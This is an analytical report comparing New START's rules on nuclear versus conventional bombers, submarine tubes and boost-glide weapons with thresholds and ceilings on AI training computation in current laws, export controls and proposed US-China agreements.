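Congress stopped the conventional Trident programme before the negotiators wrote the rule. The Navy asked for $127 million for it in the 2007 budget. Congress refused, and instead provided $20 million for research useful to every prompt-strike option, along with the money for the Academy's study. The following year the Navy asked for $175.4 million. Congress again declined to fund the plan and put $100 million into a single account for all prompt-strike research. For 2009 it removed another $43 million for reentry vehicles that could have gone on a Trident or a new sea-based missile.

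The START treaty was still in force during these years, but it gave the Navy little reason to drop the plan, because the plan would not have changed the total under START's fixed warhead counts.

The main reason for the refusals was the fear of a mistaken launch, which both the House and Senate Armed Services Committees cited when they considered the first request. Members of the House Appropriations Committee also doubted the Navy's schedule and did not want to choose a weapon before the Pentagon had compared the alternatives. Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress first refused the money in 2006, although Ford blamed Democrats for killing the plan.

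Congress did not object to the mission and continued to fund other designs for it. In 2007 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked that any resulting weapon be "clearly and unambiguously non-nuclear". This suggests that the conventional Trident lost support more because it resembled a nuclear missile than because of its purpose or price.

New START's rule may still have discouraged the Pentagon from reviving the conventional Trident plan. By 2010 the department was concentrating on boost-glide weapons, which the United States said would not count toward the treaty's limits and which would fly a different path from a nuclear missile. Both features made them more attractive than a conventional Trident, and the public record does not show how much each mattered. But officials repeatedly said that the limits left room for the missiles they wanted, and no public document attributes a cancellation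 to the counting rule.

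## Where did New START separate nuclear from conventional arms?

New START separated nuclear from conventional arms in its rules for heavy bombers. A deployed bomber equipped for nuclear weapons counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead, while a bomber equipped only for conventional weapons did not count. The United States used this rule to remove 41 B-52H bombers from its totals and kept 30 of them in service. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that these aircraft, and 56 missile tubes on American submarines, could no longer be used for nuclear weapons.

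### What made a bomber nuclear?

New START separated nuclear from conventional bombers by their equipment, regardless of what they were carrying. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a heavy bomber was nuclear if it was equipped for nuclear bombs, nuclear air-to-surface missiles or nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. A bomber with none of this equipment was neither "deployed" nor "non-deployed", so it fell outside all three limits. A conventional bomber therefore counted as zero warheads even with a full load of bombs, while a nuclear bomber counted as one even when it was empty at its base. For missiles, a reentry vehicle counted regardless of what was inside it.

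The Congressional Research Service called the figure of one warhead per nuclear bomber "arbitrary". The State Department defended it on the grounds that bombers were slow and carried no nuclear weapons day to day. That does not explain why conventional bombers were not counted at all. The United States apparently wanted them exempt so that its B-1B bombers, which no longer carried nuclear weapons, would not use up its allowance.

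New START counted far fewer warheads for nuclear bombers than they could carry. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) note in *After New START* that a B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs could therefore have carried up to 920, but they added at most 46 to the treaty's warhead count. About 500 such missiles were assigned to them, or roughly eleven for each warhead counted.

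### How a bomber left the count

A country that wanted to convert a nuclear bomber first notified the other side of the procedure it would use. The treaty's protocol allowed two procedures, both of which modified parts of the aircraft so that they could not carry nuclear arms. The country could modify the weapons bays and the external attachments for pylons, which hold weapons under the wings, or it could modify all the launcher assemblies inside and outside the aircraft.

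The owner could also devise its own procedure. The other government could ask for a demonstration and raise questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. But it had no right to reject the procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the owner could keep using it while the two sides talked.

The first conversion of each type of bomber also required an exhibition, at which the other country's inspectors learned how to recognise a converted aircraft. The treaty required the nuclear and conventional versions to be "distinguishable", meaning that satellites could observe the differences or, if satellite images were inconclusive, inspectors could see them on site. If the important change was hidden inside the aircraft, the owner also had to add an external difference, though it did not have to be visible from space.

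After converting a bomber, the owner moved it to a viewing site and kept it on the ground for 30 days so that the other country could inspect it. Once the converted bomber no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, it could fly conventional missions with any number of conventional weapons.

The treaty also barred nuclear and conventional bombers from sharing an air base, with an exception for aircraft of the same type. During the negotiations, the United States told Russia that it would use this exception for its B-52Hs. In return, it accepted extra checks. Russian inspectors visiting a mixed base could choose up to two of the conventional bombers and confirm that they still could not use nuclear weapons.

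Once a country had converted or eliminated the last nuclear bomber of a type, New START's limits no longer applied to any bomber of that type. The B-1B was the main example. It had already lost its nuclear role, but each aircraft still counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead under the 1991 START treaty because the United States had never put it through that treaty's conversion procedures.

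New START gave the United States a year to exhibit a converted B-1B, and the State Department expected to finish converting the fleet soon after the treaty took effect. The two B-1B bases, Ellsworth in South Dakota and Dyess in Texas, would then come off the list of active nuclear bomber bases. Although the converted B-1Bs would no longer be counted, Russia would still have the right to one inspection a year at either base and could examine up to three aircraft.

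The B-52H was a harder case because the United States wanted to keep both nuclear and conventional versions. The Air Force began converting aircraft by September 2015 and finished by March 2017, according to Scappatura and Tanter. Of the 41 it converted, 30 remained in the active fleet, ten were in long-term storage in Arizona, and one had been lost in an accident.

Converting the stored aircraft lowered the American totals without taking any bombers out of service. The treaty treated nuclear bombers awaiting conversion or elimination at the Arizona site as deployed, so each one counted toward all three limits even though it was not ready to fly.

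### Submarines and their missile tubes

The treaty also let countries convert missile launchers, but under a different test. A submarine's tube was no longer counted once it could not launch any SLBM, including one with conventional warheads. The tube could then hold other weapons.

Under this rule, the four Trident submarines that the United States had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles added nothing to the New START warhead total. START had counted eight warheads for each of their 96 tubes even after the conversion, or 768 in all, almost half of New START's warhead limit.

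To make this acceptable, the United States agreed to exhibit each of the four submarines within three years of the treaty's entry into force, so that Russia could confirm that the tubes could not launch SLBMs. Russian inspectors could check a submarine again if it was at a submarine base they were visiting. They could make six such checks over the life of the treaty, with no more than two on any one submarine.

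The Navy used a related provision on its 14 remaining Trident submarines. It closed four of the 24 tubes on each (The War Zone, *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*), removing 56 launchers from the count. Under START, the Navy would have had to almost destroy a submarine to remove its tubes from the count. New START allowed converted and working tubes on the same nuclear-armed submarine, provided that the United States held an exhibition to show Russia how to tell them apart.

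The United States closed these 56 tubes to reduce its number of launchers, and they gained no conventional mission. They are relevant here only because they went through the same kind of conversion as the bombers and became part of the same dispute.

### What did Russia dispute?

The treaty's limits took effect on 5 February 2018, and both countries declared that they had met them. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia's foreign ministry objected the same day to how the United States had done so. According to TASS (2018), Russia's state news agency, the ministry repeated the complaint that October, saying that the Americans had reached their totals through the "unilateral conversion" of 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, and that Russia could not verify the result.

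The complaint mattered mostly for one of the three limits. The table adds the disputed items to the totals the United States declared in February 2018. The tubes were empty, so they would have counted only as non-deployed launchers.

| Limit | Declared by the United States | With 41 bombers and 56 tubes added |
|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed delivery vehicles | 652 | 693 |
| 1,550 warheads | 1,350 | 1,391 |
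| 800 launchers and bombers | 800 | 897 |

If Russia was right, the United States exceeded the third limit by 97 but was still within the other two. The third limit was meant to restrain breakout, so the dispute was mainly about what the United States could deploy later rather than what it had deployed at the time.

Russia had a lesser complaint about four silos that the United States used for training and did not declare. Including them would bring the third total to 901. The United States said the silos were replicas that could not launch a missile, so they did not meet the treaty's definition of a training launcher. But the silos had counted under START, so Russia had some reason to ask what had changed.

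The independent analyst Pavel Podvig examined the dispute in *New START controversies* (2018), an article on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He understood that the Navy had removed the gas generators that eject a missile from its tube and had bolted the covers shut. A shipyard could reverse both changes, and Podvig understood that the United States did not deny this. It replied that the treaty did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible. While the treaty lasted, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes still could not launch missiles.

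A key phrase in the protocol required a country to convert a launcher or bomber so that the other could "confirm the results of the conversion". Russia took this to mean that it had to be satisfied with the conversion. But if the procedure was ambiguous, the protocol required only a demonstration, and it had no provision for what would happen if the demonstration did not convince the other country.

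Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point and suggested that the Navy pour concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after a reader directed him to the list of permitted procedures. The owner could choose which procedure to use, and the options included making a tube too small for a missile and removing its gas generator. The text of the treaty therefore favored the American case, although Russia's was stronger on the engineering.

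Bomber conversions raised a subtler verification problem. Podvig did not have the details, but he understood that the conversion mostly concerned a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft. Inspectors could see whether the socket was there, but they found it harder to verify that the equipment behind it was gone. Scappatura and Tanter likewise read Russia's complaint as referring to electronics in the weapons bay that inspectors had no means of testing.

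The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank critical of the treaty, wrote that meeting Russia's demands would have required the United States to give up several Trident submarines and most of its nuclear bombers, or a comparable number of ICBMs. That estimate is plausible if the United States had to count all the disputed items. Removing two submarines with 24 tubes each and 49 bombers, for instance, would eliminate the excess of 97. But the estimate leaves out the possibility that a more permanent conversion would have satisfied Russia with smaller cuts.

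### An argument that outlived the treaty

In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that would only have set out their differences, but they never issued one. In 2018 a Russian foreign ministry official said that the two countries could discuss extending the treaty only when the United States returned to full compliance. By January 2019 Russia had told Congress in an unsigned letter that it had been unable to confirm the Trident conversions since 2015, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019).

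Russia nevertheless agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, although the dispute had not been publicly settled. In May, Russia renewed its complaint, according to The Organization for World Peace's *Russia Raises Concerns Over U.S. Compliance With Nuclear Treaty*, and the United States again insisted that it was complying. The extension suggests that Russia considered the conversions a real grievance but not one worth losing the treaty over.

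The American reply rested on Russia's right to inspect, but inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not resume. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It then stopped sending the required data and notifications, including those about its own conversions, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The treaty expired in February 2026 with the argument unresolved.

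By then, American officials had described how easily they could reverse the bomber conversions. A December 2024 law authorised the Air Force to restore the B-52Hs' nuclear capability once New START was no longer in force. If the administration chose to do this, the work had to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The Air Force estimated the cost at $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*), which is $150,000 each for 30 aircraft.

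An official in the B-52 programme office said of the work, "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot quoted by Scappatura and Tanter, called the original conversion "a hedge against future uncertainty". These statements support Russia's claim that the conversions were reversible, but they do not show that the United States restored any aircraft while the treaty was in force, and no public record suggests that it did.

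The treaty's expiry did not immediately undo the conversions. *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, published by The War Zone soon afterwards, reported that 30 of the 76 B-52Hs could still use only conventional weapons, though the Air Force said it was ready to change that if directed. The closed submarine tubes also remained out of use. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article by a US Navy officer, still listed 20 operational tubes per submarine.

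Restoring the bombers would also add less firepower than one might expect. Thirty more B-52Hs could carry up to 600 more cruise missiles, but the existing 46 nuclear bombers already had room for almost twice as many as the Air Force had assigned to them. Without more missiles, the extra aircraft would mainly let the Air Force spread the same missiles across more bombers. Podvig similarly argued about the submarines that the United States could add many warheads to its deployed forces with or without the disputed tubes.

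### How two other treaties handled payload

The 1991 START treaty also distinguished between nuclear and conventional arms on bombers, but it based the distinction on the cruise missiles a bomber was equipped to carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. A bomber without that equipment counted as one, even if it could carry 16 or more nuclear bombs and short-range missiles. Equipping a B-52 for conventional cruise missiles instead of nuclear ones could therefore reduce its count from ten to one. The owner could reduce the count to zero only by converting the aircraft so that it could carry no nuclear weapons.

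New START dropped the distinction between cruise missiles and bombs but kept the one between nuclear and conventional bombers. This simplified the counting but made conversion more important, because converting a bomber became the only way to change how it counted without scrapping it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 took the opposite approach and, despite its name, banned American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. An inspector who found one did not need to know what it carried. But both countries also had to give up conventional missiles of those ranges on land, though they could still launch them from ships and aircraft.

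New START's bomber rule, by contrast, let the United States keep the B-1B fleet and 30 B-52Hs for conventional missions without using any of its nuclear allowance. In return, the United States had to modify the aircraft, show Russia the differences and accept repeated inspections. An inspection could establish only that a bomber was incapable of nuclear use on the day of the visit, so Russia had to trust that the Air Force would not later reverse the work. The modification was at least physical, so it took time and left something to inspect, which might not be true of an exemption for certain uses of AI chips.

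## Which weapons did the rule fail to catch?

New START's counting rule covered ballistic missiles whatever they carried, but only if they met the treaty's definition of a ballistic missile. The United States held that its conventional boost-glide weapons did not meet this definition because they glide for most of their flight. Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile also fell outside the treaty's definitions. Either country could raise such weapons in the treaty's joint commission, but the other could keep deploying them during the talks.

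### A definition based on flight path

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts like a thrown ball, mostly above the atmosphere. New START defined it as a weapon-delivery vehicle with a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path. A boost-glide weapon starts on a similar rocket, but its glider soon drops back into the atmosphere and uses lift to fly the rest of the way unpowered, at more than five times the speed of sound.

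The missile warhead count depended on this definition because New START counted a reentry vehicle only if it was on a deployed ICBM or SLBM. Suppose the United States had put the same conventional explosive on two land-based rockets of intercontinental range, one with an ordinary reentry vehicle and the other with a glider. The first would have added one delivery vehicle and one warhead to the American totals. The second could have reached the same target, but on the American reading it would have added nothing.

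The treaty's limits also depended on range. They covered land-based ballistic missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres and submarine-launched ones with ranges above 600 kilometres. A land-based glider with a range of 3,000 kilometres would therefore have escaped the limits even on a ballistic path, while a submarine-launched glider with the same range escaped only because it did not follow one.

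### New types and new kinds

Article V dealt with weapons that did not yet exist. A new ICBM, SLBM or nuclear heavy bomber that met the existing definitions was a "new type" and counted like any other. An offensive weapon of strategic range that met none of those definitions was a "new kind", and a country that believed the other was developing one could take the question to the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

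This added little to either side's rights. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that either country could already put any issue on the Commission's agenda, and that the treaty mentioned new kinds of weapons "only for emphasis".

The two governments also disagreed about what a new kind was. During the negotiations, the United States said it would not treat future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as new kinds if they fell outside the existing definitions. Russia appears to have held that a new kind could be nuclear or conventional, according to *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020), a proposal for a successor treaty. The American reading made payload matter again, because it exempted a conventional glider partly for being conventional and could not have exempted a nuclear glider on the same grounds.

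If the United States had deployed a conventional glider and Russia had objected, the United States would have had to try to resolve the dispute in the Commission, but would not have had to delay deployment. Vaddi and Acton thought such a dispute would almost certainly end in deadlock. The Commission could adjust inspection procedures and similar details, but changing the treaty's main obligations required an amendment.

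### The American gliders

In the 2000s the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on a glider that could ride on a modified Peacekeeper, a retired land-based ICBM. The Congressional Research Service reports that they suspended the programme after test failures. New START still listed the Peacekeeper as an existing type of ICBM because some of its silos remained. If the programme had continued, Russia could have argued that a glider launched on a Peacekeeper should count under the treaty.

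In 2012 the Pentagon dropped "global" from the mission's name, which let it consider putting a glider on a sea-based intermediate-range missile. The Army and Navy now share one design, the Common Hypersonic Glide Body. The Navy's part of the work received $512 million in fiscal 2020, and the Navy requested $1.4 billion for 2022. The services aborted three flight tests in 2023 and completed two in 2024. In May 2025 the Navy ran another test, using cold gas to push the missile out before its motor ignited. By the end of that year, the delays had pushed back the weapon's fielding dates.

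The Navy had more to gain from keeping its conventional gliders outside the definition of an SLBM than a few extra places under the treaty's ceilings. Article IV allowed deployed SLBM launchers only on ballistic missile submarines, and Vaddi and Acton expected the Navy to put the gliders on attack submarines or surface ships. The treaty would have forbidden that if the gliders had been SLBMs.

The Air Force has its own glider, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon. In 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Hypersonic Nuclear Weapon Is Already On its Way* described it as in production, with an estimated range of 1,600 kilometres. If the Air Force had armed a converted B-52H with it while the treaty was in force, neither the aircraft nor the weapon would have counted toward its limits.

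The same article finds signs of an American nuclear glider. The Navy and Air Force asked for about $280 million in fiscal 2027 for research on nuclear reentry systems, and the Air Force's budget papers mention boost-glide designs. As recently as March 2024, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Congress, "We are only acquiring conventional hypersonics." He argued that this made other countries less likely to mistake an American launch for a nuclear one. A nuclear glider would weaken that argument and fall outside the exemption the United States claimed during the New START talks.

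### Russia's three weapons

Russia's Avangard is also a glider, but it counted toward the limits because Russia began fielding it in 2019 on an ICBM that was already subject to the treaty. Russia acknowledged that the limits applied to the combination. About a dozen were active in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, each carried by an old SS-19 missile in a silo. They would have taken up less than 2 per cent of the 700 delivery vehicles Russia was allowed. A later glider on a purpose-built rocket might have escaped the limits, because neither the glider nor the rocket would have belonged to a type of ballistic missile.

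Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a large nuclear warhead and, according to the Pentagon, an intercontinental range. It travels underwater, so it was neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. Russia held that bringing it under New START would require an amendment. Vaddi and Acton cite Russian press reports of more than 30 Poseidons, with six or eight on each carrier submarine.

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, which gives it a practically unlimited range. In August 2019 an accident during its development killed five Russian scientists and released radiation, reportedly while a crew was recovering a missile that had crashed in a test.

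Vaddi and Acton predicted in 2020 that neither weapon would enter service before New START expired, even if the treaty was extended, and they seem to have been right. Russia announced tests of both in October 2025, four months before the treaty expired. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy* called the tests successful and pointed out that the treaty had constrained neither system.

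| Weapon | Payload | Did it fall under New START's limits? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US glider on a modified Peacekeeper | Conventional | No, on the American reading | Suspended after test failures |
| US Army and Navy glider | Conventional | No, on the American reading | In flight testing in 2025, behind schedule |
| Avangard | Nuclear | Yes, through its rocket | About a dozen active in 2026 |
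| Poseidon | Nuclear | No | Tested in 2025 |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear | No | Tested in 2025 |

The rule missed four weapons because its list of vehicles did not cover them. Two of the four are nuclear, so a rule that counted only nuclear warheads on missiles and bombers would have missed them too.

### Could a glider destroy a missile in its silo?

Uncounted conventional gliders matter to a nuclear treaty mainly if they can threaten nuclear forces. *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* (Sanchez, 2025) tests whether they can. It models a weapon that hits a silo's cover at hypersonic speed and damages it so badly that the missile inside cannot launch. The weapon needs no large explosive charge because an object moving at about three kilometres per second has roughly as much kinetic energy as the same weight of TNT releases.

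Sanchez found that American gliders would be about as effective against silos as nuclear-armed ballistic missiles if the gliders were as accurate as their designers intended. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius around the target within which half of all shots land. According to Science & Global Security's *In the Journal* (2025), the editors' summary of the volume containing the study, gliders may have a significant capability against silos once that radius is under five metres.

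A standard formula, which Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, also uses, shows why a few metres make such a difference. If a weapon destroys every target within a radius R of where it lands, and its circular error probable is C, the chance that one shot succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

This example uses five metres for R, a round number. With an error of ten metres, the aim for the conventional Trident, one weapon has a 16 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and an attacker would need 14 weapons for a 90 per cent chance. With an error of five metres, one weapon has a 50 per cent chance. With an error of three metres, one weapon has an 85 per cent chance, and two weapons raise it above 90 per cent.

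The main uncertainty is therefore whether gliders can reach that accuracy, and the editors of Science & Global Security called the American goals very ambitious. Arthur and Kemp (2025) offer some support for those goals in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*. They simulated intercontinental flights, including errors from gravity, the atmosphere and the instruments. Combining a missile's own sensors with satellite navigation could fix its position to within a metre if the satellites covered the whole route and the reentry vehicle could manoeuvre enough to use the information. An opponent might well try to jam those signals in wartime. Kemp supervised Sanchez's doctoral thesis, so the two studies are not wholly independent.

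In the thesis *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons* (2024), Sanchez found that conventional gliders might be as effective as nuclear missiles against silos, even with the accuracy already reported for hypersonic vehicles, but only if they attacked in a way that left them highly vulnerable to missile defences.

The closest thing to a rebuttal of the 2025 study was published before it. Snyder doubted that conventional weapons accurate to three metres could reliably destroy silos through their covers, though an accuracy of one or two metres might be enough. A layer of soil, extra shielding or a cage of wires could slow a weapon before it struck. Snyder was mainly considering subsonic cruise missiles with explosive charges, so these doubts apply less directly to a glider that relies on its speed.

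Snyder nevertheless concluded that silos were vulnerable to another kind of conventional attack. An American cruise missile that burrows into the ground near a silo and explodes could shake the missile inside hard enough to disable it. Snyder calculated kill probabilities typically well above 90 per cent for the Tomahawk and an air-launched equivalent, comparable to those of American nuclear ballistic missiles. New START did not count conventional cruise missiles either. If Snyder is right, a treaty that counted every glider would still leave Russia's silos exposed to cruise missiles, although these are slower and would give more warning.

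Both studies estimate the chance of destroying a silo, but Russia also has missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, so neither finding means that the United States could disarm Russia. The number of conventional weapons within range matters as much as their quality, and the American gliders closest to entering service lack intercontinental range.

Sanchez notes that the results also apply to ballistic missile reentry vehicles. A conventional reentry vehicle and a conventional glider of equal speed and accuracy would pose much the same danger to a silo, but New START counted only the reentry vehicle.

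### Wider definitions for a later treaty

Vaddi and Acton proposed adding gliders to the definitions. Any land-based missile with a range over 5,500 kilometres that relied on unpowered aerodynamic lift for most of its flight would count, whether its payload was nuclear or conventional. Nuclear-powered torpedoes would count too. A glider's range would be the farthest it could fly without exceeding the highest speed it had reached in any test, so a country could not hide a long range by testing over short distances. Early-warning satellites could probably track almost the whole flight and supply the data.

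They would have banned nuclear-powered cruise missiles, including research on them. They would have allowed long-range air-launched ballistic and glide missiles only on bombers that counted toward the limits or on short-range tactical aircraft. This rule would have kept the United States from arming its converted B-52Hs with glide missiles, and Russia from putting its Kinzhal missile on the Tu-22M, a medium bomber that New START did not cover.

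The proposed replacement for Article V would reverse the default. A new kind of strategic weapon, nuclear or conventional, would count as soon as a country deployed it, and the commission would negotiate only practical details, such as inspections. The parties would attach lists of weapons that they did and did not regard as new kinds and declare each year what they had under development. Drafters of a limit on AI computation would similarly have to decide whether training methods not yet invented would count by default.

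However, the proposal has a large exemption. It would not count sea-launched conventional gliders or any ground-launched glider with a range below 5,500 kilometres, and together these categories cover the Army and Navy weapon. Vaddi and Acton saw a strong case in theory for counting the sea-launched conventional gliders, but dropped the idea because treaty inspectors have never had access to attack submarines and surface ships. Sea-launched nuclear gliders would count, so whether a glider at sea counted would again depend on its payload, and each country would have to rely on its own intelligence to tell nuclear gliders from conventional ones.

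*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) suggested transparency instead of a limit for the exempt weapons at sea. Twice a year, the two countries would confidentially tell each other how many conventional gliders and how many nuclear and conventional cruise missiles they had deployed at sea, in two range bands. This might prevent exaggerated fears, but either country could still build as many as it liked.

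Sanchez also recommended counting conventional gliders of intercontinental range. The thesis adds that countries should not arm gliders with nuclear weapons. It also recommends that they forgo conventional gliders faster than about fifteen times the speed of sound, because leaders might mistake them for a nuclear strike on the capital.

### Did the rule push development towards gliders?

The exemption gave the United States a reason to prefer gliders, since it could build them without giving up any nuclear missiles. Sanchez warns that the United States could use the same argument under any later treaty with similar counting rules. But there is little historical evidence that this incentive drove the programmes.

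American work on gliders began years before the New START talks. The Congressional Research Service dates the Pentagon's shift towards them to the last years of the Bush administration and the first years of Obama's, when Congress was refusing to fund the conventional Trident. During the talks, the United States told Russia that gliders would not count towards the treaty's limits. Existing plans seem to have shaped the American reading of the treaty at least as much as the treaty shaped the plans.

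The 2012 change also does not fit well with the idea that the Pentagon was trying to evade the treaty. The exemption was more valuable for the intercontinental glider, because a shorter-range land-based missile would not have counted anyway. The Pentagon moved to shorter ranges after the longer-range tests had failed.

The ceilings also put little pressure on the United States. In February 2018 it was 48 delivery vehicles and 200 warheads below its limits, more than the whole Trident plan would have used. It had no room under the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers, but putting conventional missiles in existing submarine tubes would not have added to that count. An uncounted weapon would have been more of an advantage under tighter limits.

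President Putin has repeatedly named American missile defences as a main reason for Russia's new weapons. A government has motives for saying so, but the designs fit the claim, since all three could get past or around those defences. Avangard was the only one of the three that counted under the treaty, and the only one known to have entered service before the treaty expired.

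## Which AI limits count regardless of use?

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 caps the computation a developer may use to train a model. The European Union, California and New York instead use computation to decide which developers have extra duties. Two detailed proposals for an agreement between the United States and China would go further. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training above a fixed size, with exemptions for some uses. The AI Futures Project's plan would register nearly all AI chips but apply different rules to training models and to serving customers.

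### Thresholds that trigger duties

A threshold triggers duties for anyone who crosses it, such as publishing a safety plan. A ceiling is a limit that no one may cross, as New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was. Ignoring use matters much less under a threshold than under a ceiling, because a harmless project that crosses a threshold has to do extra paperwork but can still go ahead.

Both kinds of rule tend to count computation because it depends on physical equipment. A United Nations advisory brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), explains that large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can also restrict access to chips and measure their capacity.

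The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The developer can argue that its model should not have the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold.

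Use still matters under the Act. A model that could only forecast the weather would not be general-purpose, so it would not count however much computation was used to train it. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An arms-control agreement with the same exemptions would leave out the uses that rival governments fear most.

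California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Both laws cover models general enough for many tasks, regardless of how customers use them, and neither forbids a training run because of its size.

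Any such number will become outdated. LawAI, a legal research group, warned in comments on a California policy report that better algorithms could make training thresholds obsolete. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, could have the same effect, as could greater use of computation after training.

An earlier American rule set different reporting thresholds for different kinds of training data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

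The order applied a stricter threshold to a field that worried the government, rather than exempting safe uses. The word "mainly" left an obvious loophole, since a developer could add ordinary text until biological data made up less than half of the total. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so there is little evidence of how the distinction would have worked.

### Quotas for countries and labels for chips

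The United States has also tried both designs in its export controls on chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a plan to set quotas on AI chip imports for most countries. It exempted 18 close allies from the quotas and kept existing restrictions on China and Russia. Most other countries could each import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security standards could apply to import more.

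A chip counted toward the quota whether the buyer wanted it for cancer research or for training a large language model. But orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count. The government expected this exemption to cover most orders, including those from universities and hospitals. The plan could therefore spare many harmless users without anyone having to check what they did with the chips.

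In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the plan and not enforce it, so the quotas were never tested in practice.

A separate export rule from October 2023 took account of a chip's intended use. It exempted chips that the manufacturer had not designed or marketed for data centres if their total processing performance was below 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's. Most gaming graphics cards were therefore exempt. Faster gaming cards were still controlled, though their sellers could qualify for a lighter procedure.

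The distinction was hard to maintain because similar hardware can serve both markets. Nvidia used the same processor design in its RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40 data-centre card. The RTX 4090 was slightly too fast for the exemption, so Nvidia made a version for China that was just slow enough to qualify. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were repurposing Nvidia gaming cards for AI.

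The damage may have been limited, because many weak chips are a poor substitute for a few strong ones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) argues that delays between chips and shortages of memory make such combinations inefficient. It notes that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models. If that is right, the limit on speed protected the rule better than the test of the manufacturer's intent did. New START's bomber rule at least required the owner to modify the aircraft, whereas a gaming card could qualify because of how its maker designed and sold it.

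### A ceiling on training

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth the size of the largest runs in 2025. The training of several well-known models exceeded this limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could keep running existing models.

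A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would give an international technical body all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so that a more efficient new algorithm would not turn a medium-sized run into a dangerous one. Developers would not need to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

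The agreement would set a tighter limit on further training of existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The agreement could not recall those copies, so it would prohibit anyone from adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to them, which would allow small adjustments but not large improvements.

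The table shows the default for each kind of run and what an exemption could change.

| Training run | Default rule | Possible exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report | None needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring | Presumption of approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Allowed under supervision |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | Prohibited | Not specified |

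Under the draft's separate hardware rule, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work on the same job. A hospital with two servers of eight H100s each could keep them unmonitored, but a third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rule. The hospital would still own the chips and could use them remotely if they had to move to a larger site.

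Each country would have 120 days to find these groups, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. START similarly treated most launchers as loaded until their owner eliminated them.

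The hardware rule would slow some secret runs much more than others. At full rated speed, a group of 16 H100s would need about a week for 10^22 operations, about 73 days for 10^23 and about two years for 10^24. The rule would therefore protect the ban on large new models better than the ban on improving old ones, even if real training took two or three times as long.

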